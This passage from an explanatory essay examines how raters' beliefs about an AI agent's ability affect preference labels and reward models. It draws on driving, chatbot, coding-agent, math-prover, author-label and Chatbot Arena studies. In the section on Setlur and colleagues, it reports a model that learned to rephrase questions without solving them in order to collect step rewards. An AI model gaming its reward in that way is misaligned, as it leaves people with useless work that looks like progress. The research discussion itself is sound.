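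Longer demonstrations help only up to a point. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, a labeler would need to watch 59 drives if the car falls on 5% of them, and about 3,000 if it falls on 0.1%. If the current car never takes the cliff road, no number of representative drives will show how it would perform there.

Dandekar and colleagues weight the size of each mistake by how often the agent visits the state, so a large mistake in a rare state can do as much harm as a small one in a common state. With γ = 0.9, a mistake of 100 in a state that takes up 0.1% of the agent's discounted time can do harm of up to 1, and so can a mistake of 0.5 in a state that takes up 20%. Yet a representative video would contain roughly 200 times as much footage of the second state.

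A better rule would be to report failure rates from a large representative sample and choose the videos separately. For example, the developer could run 100 drives along the cliff, tell every labeler how many ended in a fall, and show two falls and two safe arrivals. If the true rate is 5%, there is about a 4% chance that so few drives end in a fall that the cliff road looks like the better choice. Running the car there on purpose would also provide data on a road that it normally avoids.

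The videos might still influence labelers more than the number does. Dandekar and colleagues cite earlier research in which small amounts of unrepresentative data biased people's preferences, and a labeler who has watched two falls in four videos may find 5% hard to believe. Before labeling starts, the developer could ask labelers how many of the next 100 drives they expect to end in a fall, and correct those whose answers are far from the recorded rate. To make it harder to steer labelers' beliefs, the developer could also fix the rule for choosing videos before running the drives and let someone outside the project check the count.

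## Does this apply to people who compare language-model answers?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed what raters believe a language model can do and then measured which of two answers they prefer. Dandekar and colleagues ran their human study on driving and mention language-model agents only in passing. The closest chatbot experiment changed people's beliefs about a model but measured their impressions of it, not their choices between answers.

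In that experiment, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each work with one of six GPT or Claude models. Participants first saw a web page that gave the model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model from the same family for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest. Everyone then used the model to create an image, write a message about a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

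The page changed what people expected. Before using the model, people who had read about a stronger one rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 for those who had read about a weaker one (p = 0.0009). Morabito and colleagues report that this gap narrowed with use but did not close, although the main text gives significance tests only for the ratings made before use. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, and the description had no detectable effect on it.

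People who expected a strong model also seem to have left more of the work to it. Their acronyms scored about twice as high for similarity to the model's wording as those of people who expected a weak one (0.32 against 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the people who expected a stronger model were, by design, using weaker models on average, so some of this difference could come from the models.

Morabito and colleagues' experiment does not establish their conclusion that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure expectations at least as much as they measure the models. No participant compared two answers, and Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard the paper mentions, hides the models' names until people have voted.

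### Finished answers and unfinished work

The belief-based model suggests that raters' beliefs about a chatbot's abilities should have little effect on ordinary comparisons, because an answer is usually complete when the rater reads it and the rater has nothing left to forecast. Two raters who want the same things and understand the answers in the same way should make the same choices, even if one thinks the chatbot is much more capable.

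A rater's opinion of the model could still affect how they compare finished answers. A rater who cannot check a claim may rely on their opinion of the model to decide whether the claim is true. A rater who thinks about training may also worry that rewarding a confident, detailed answer will teach a weak model to invent details elsewhere, even if this answer is correct. That worry resembles the fear that a car will go over the cliff while imitating a good clip, and the belief-based formula accounts for neither.

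Plans, reasoning steps and unfinished agent tasks do have a continuation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater compares two recordings of a coding agent repairing a payment system. In one, the agent has finished a small patch that works, which is worth 2. In the other, it is halfway through rewriting the whole module. A completed rewrite is worth 5 because it prevents future faults, but a failed one is worth −3 because someone has to undo it. If the agent has a chance p of completing the rewrite, the half-finished version is worth

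5p − 3(1 − p) = 8p − 3,

which is more than the patch when p is above 62.5%.

A rater who thinks the agent has an 80% chance of success values the rewrite at 3.4 and, with α = 1, chooses it 80% of the time. A rater who thinks the chance is 40% values it at 0.2 and chooses it 14% of the time. If the recordings instead continue until the rewrite is complete and working, both raters choose it 95% of the time.

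Small differences in raters' expectations compound over long tasks. Suppose the rewrite needs ten more steps and all of them have to succeed. A rater who expects each step to succeed 97% of the time gives the rewrite a 74% chance of success and chooses it 71% of the time. A rater who expects 94% gives it a 54% chance and chooses it 33% of the time.

### Whose continuation should an evaluator assume?

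The rewrite's value also depends on who finishes it. An expert programmer might rescue a half-finished rewrite that the agent would ruin. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) studied a similar question in mathematics in *Rewarding Progress*, using automatic scores instead of human labels. One language model writes a solution step by step, and another policy, called the prover, tries to finish the solution from different points. A step's score is how much it changes the prover's chance of reaching the correct answer. This score is the step's advantage, as in the belief-based model, but with the prover in place of the agent the labeler imagines.

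A very weak prover fails after almost any step, and a very strong one succeeds after almost any step, so in both cases nearly all steps score close to zero. One way to make a stronger prover is to let a model try K times and keep a correct answer if it finds one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time after a good step and 5% of the time after a poor one:

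| Attempts K | Success after the good step | Success after the poor step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| 4 | 59% | 19% | 40 points |
| 32 | 99.9% | 81% | 19 points |
| 128 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1 points |

The experiments by Setlur and colleagues followed this pattern. Provers that made 4 attempts were better at guiding the search of a model with 2 billion parameters than provers that made 2 or 32. A model with 27 billion parameters gained more from a prover with 9 billion than from one its own size. When the researchers rewarded steps by a strong prover's chance of succeeding after them, the model learned to rephrase the question without solving it, because a strong prover can still succeed after a useless step.

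These results give evaluators a reason not to imagine a perfect agent. A rater who pictures an expert completing the rewrite cannot tell a tidy half-finished version from a tangled one, because the expert would finish either one well. However, Setlur and colleagues chose provers that made training faster, and they also rewarded the model for correct final answers. If human preferences are the only training signal, a rater who imagines the wrong agent finishing the work could teach the model to begin rewrites that it cannot complete. The theory in *Rewarding Progress* includes a related condition that the prover must not rank steps too differently from the model in training.

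Developers can avoid much of this forecasting by asking people whether each step is correct, as some earlier work on mathematical reasoning did, although a correct step may not help solve the problem.

### What raters are asked to judge

Participants in the driving study knew that their preferences would help improve the car, but published procedures for comparing language models ask people to focus on the answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive. In *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a model from the company Cohere, raters scored two answers from 1 to 5, could mark common types of failure, and then chose between them. Raters in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) compared answers with a reference solution and put correctness first, without seeing the models' names or training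 methods.

People who follow such instructions have little reason to think about what the model will be able to do after training. But three procedures are too few to show what is usual, and at least two of them were used to evaluate finished models. A company that trains coding agents may tell its raters much more.

### Changing the supposed author

Several experiments have varied who people believe wrote a text. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected 16,200 judgements from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker compared a text written by a human with one written by a language model and chose the more readable paragraph, the clearer summary or the more persuasive argument. The texts had correct author labels, swapped labels or no labels.

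In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used the same three conditions with 556 people. Participants read passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small story in many styles, alongside GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. For each style, they chose the passage that matched it better.

The table shows how often people chose the text that a human had really written:

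| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |
| Literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% |

Zhu and colleagues describe a preference of over 30% for texts labelled as human. When the labels are correct, that is roughly the relative increase over no labels. The absolute increase is about 15 or 16 percentage points, which is still large. Under the logistic rule, labels of this strength would turn a tie into a 66% to 69% preference for the text labelled as human, compared with 57% in the literary study.

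In the Mechanical Turk study, even workers who saw unlabelled texts had beliefs about who wrote them, because they had to guess which text was human-written before choosing. They guessed wrong about half the time for rephrasing and persuasion, and 43% of the time for summaries.

The available experiments on labels that name particular AI models use language models as judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Google's Gemini model chose texts labelled as Claude's 11% of the time in one condition and 51% of the time under false labels. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), showing eight model judges the true author of each medical answer reduced their preference for their own answers by only about 8%. These results matter to developers who replace human raters with models, but they are weak evidence about people. Haverals and Martin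 found that swapping the labels moved their model judges' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's by 13.7.

### Why an author label is a poor test of beliefs about ability

Readers in these two human studies judged finished texts, so a forecast of what the author would do next cannot explain the results. Some readers may have trusted the supposed AI text less. Others may prefer human authors, and that preference would remain however capable the models became. Zhu and colleagues suspect that pride plays a part, because people do not want to give up their creative superiority, but they did not test this.

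One label in the literary study also carried prestige because it named Queneau and his translator, while the other said "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found a similar effect, but only with language models as judges.

A label can also change how carefully people read. In *LLM-Generated Tips Rival Expert-Created Tips in Helping Students Answer Quantum-Computing Questions* (2024), students scored higher when their tip was labeled as written by a language model, regardless of who had written it. The paper's explanation is that the label made students examine the tip more closely.

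RLHF comparisons also differ from these experiments because both answers often come from the model in training. When one text seems human and the other seems to come from an AI, distrust of AI lowers only one score. But if a rater's distrust lowers both scores equally, the choice stays the same.

### Higher standards, same ranking

Votes on Chatbot Arena fit this idea of cancellation. Visitors to the site write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed.

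For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among the 14 pairs that appeared often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share also rose among people who kept returning, so a change in who was voting cannot fully explain the increase. Yet in 2024, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a threshold, r, for an acceptable answer. If the voter sees the answers' qualities as q_a and q_b, the voter rejects both when

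max(q_a, q_b) < r,

and otherwise chooses the better one. Suppose the qualities are 5 and 4. A voter with a threshold of 3 chooses the first answer, and a voter with a threshold of 6 rejects both, but they agree about which is better. The virtual dog's trainers may have done something similar when they judged the same step against different expectations.

The study did not measure expectations, so other changes in the voters could have contributed. If rising expectations are the cause, they are expectations of AI in general, because voters did not know which models they were judging. The result therefore supports the view that a shared standard has little effect on comparisons of finished answers. The study did not test whether trust in a particular agent affects comparisons of unfinished work.

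### What if raters have no settled preference?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often form preferences on the spot, which offers a competing explanation for shifts in labels. Seeing an author label or a crash video could change a rater's preference without changing any forecast. An algorithm designed to separate the rater's goals from the rater's beliefs may then estimate goals that the rater never had.

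The evidence comes from two datasets of ratings. In one, a person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In the other, people rated how harmful prompts were, and 16.7% of their ratings of prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

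This is good evidence that some ratings are unstable, but comparisons may be more stable. A person who is unsure whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 may still reliably prefer it to a rude reply. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between answers of clearly different quality probably reflect real preferences.

Comparisons are not perfectly stable either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Ordinary noise could produce that rate even if their preferences were fixed. A rater who picks their favoured answer 80% of the time would match their earlier choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Repeating a comparison therefore cannot, by itself, distinguish a weak but settled preference from one that the rater makes up each time.

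If raters disagree about the coding agent's half-finished rewrite only because some trust the agent more, they should agree once they see the completed work. But if they have no settled view of what makes a good repair, they may keep changing their minds even when both repairs are finished.
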